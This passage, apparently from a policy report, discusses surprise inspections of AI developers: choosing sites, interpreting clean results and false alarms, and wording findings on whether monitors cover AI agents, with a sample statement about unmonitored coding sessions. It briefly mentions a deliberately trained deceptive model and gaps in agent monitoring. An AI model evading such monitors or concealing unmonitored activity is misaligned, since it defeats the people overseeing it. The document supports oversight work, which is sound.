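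Both lines of research also support choosing some sites deliberately. Duflo and colleagues estimate that inspections of plants chosen by the Gujarat regulator reduced pollution three times as much as the same number of random inspections. Johnson and colleagues estimate that OSHA could have prevented up to twice as many injuries by sending inspectors where a visit was likely to prevent the most. An AI inspectorate could use tip-offs, incidents and sudden jumps in computing use to choose some of the sites it visits. It should still choose others at random, because nobody may yet suspect the developer with the worst problem.

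A clean result is less reassuring when inspectors already had good reason to suspect a violation. If a credible tip-off puts the chance of a violation at 60%, a clean surprise visit with a 40% detection rate lowers that chance only to about 47%. The inspectors should return and use a different method instead of closing the case.

### False alarms

Inspectors can also report a violation that isn't there. For example, a safety team might train a deceptive model for research, and the model's transcripts would look alarming to an inspector who didn't know about the project.

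If inspectors wrongly accused 5% of innocent developers, they would accuse 4 of the 80 innocent developers in the first example and catch 8 of the 20 violators, so a third of their accusations would be false. The chance that a developer with a clean result is in violation would rise only from 13% to about 14%. False alarms therefore matter mainly for how people treat a finding. The chance of a false alarm grows with the number of checks. An inspector who runs 100 independent checks, each with a 1% chance of a false alarm, has a 63% chance of at least one.

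Nightingale and colleagues could assume that their surveillance raised no false alarms because laboratories follow up every positive sample until they have confirmed it. Inspectors can similarly secure the relevant records, ask the developer to explain a suspicious result, and then check the explanation against a second source that the responsible team does not control. Charnock and colleagues suggest giving developers a limited time to correct factual errors before publication, while evaluators keep the final say over the text. An inspector who publishes too quickly could delay a launch over a false alarm and give the company good grounds for refusing the next visit.

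### How to word the result

A company will want to tell customers that it passed, and it may cite a clean check of its monitoring as proof that its models are safe.

Charnock and colleagues warn that merely announcing that a review took place can create a false sense of security. An outsider who learns only that inspectors visited has no reason to revise the original 20%. Charnock and colleagues also discuss agreements that let a developer block publication of the findings. Under such an agreement, silence after a visit could mean that the inspectors found something serious, or just that the company prefers secrecy.

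"The inspectors found no unmonitored agents" is too broad unless they examined every agent. A more useful statement would be:

> On 14 and 15 April, four inspectors checked whether monitors covered agents on the company's main coding platform. The company learned of the visit 40 minutes before the inspectors opened the first record. They drew 300 sessions at random from the previous 90 days and found a monitoring record for each, so probably fewer than 1% of sessions on that platform were unmonitored. The company refused access to the research cluster, and the inspectors did not examine any rented computers. They also did not test whether the monitors recognise misbehaviour. This result applies until the company changes the platform's monitoring or adds a new way to launch agents.

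A clean sample of 300 can't support a figure lower than 1%, and that figure applies only to that platform. If the inspectors have measured their detection rate, for example by checking how many planted gaps they find, they should publish that too.

Inspectors should list what they did not examine next to the main finding, because a journalist or customer may read only the first paragraph. They should say why they left out each system, since running out of time is very different from being refused access. They should also explain why they could not interview certain staff and why the company had already deleted certain records, if they know. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, asks evaluators to be open about their methods, their findings and the nature of their access. It also asks companies to let evaluators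 explain where their conclusions differ from one another's and from those of the company's staff.

Redactions need similar treatment. Charnock and colleagues note that METR's Frontier Risk Report left out some supporting context without marking each omission. They recommend that evaluators state whether redactions affect their conclusions. For instance, if a company removes the name of the only platform that failed, readers need to know that the published list is incomplete.

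An expiry condition for inspection findings works better than a fixed expiry date alone. Brundage and colleagues propose that audit findings lapse automatically when a key assumption behind them no longer holds. A new model with the same permissions might not affect a finding about monitoring coverage, but a new tool for launching agents could invalidate it immediately. The developer would have to tell the inspectors about such changes, and they could check on a later visit whether it had done so.

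The inspection contract can also forbid the company from calling the visit a certification, and from quoting the finding without the list of what the inspectors did not check. It can let the inspectors correct a misleading claim in public without the company's permission.
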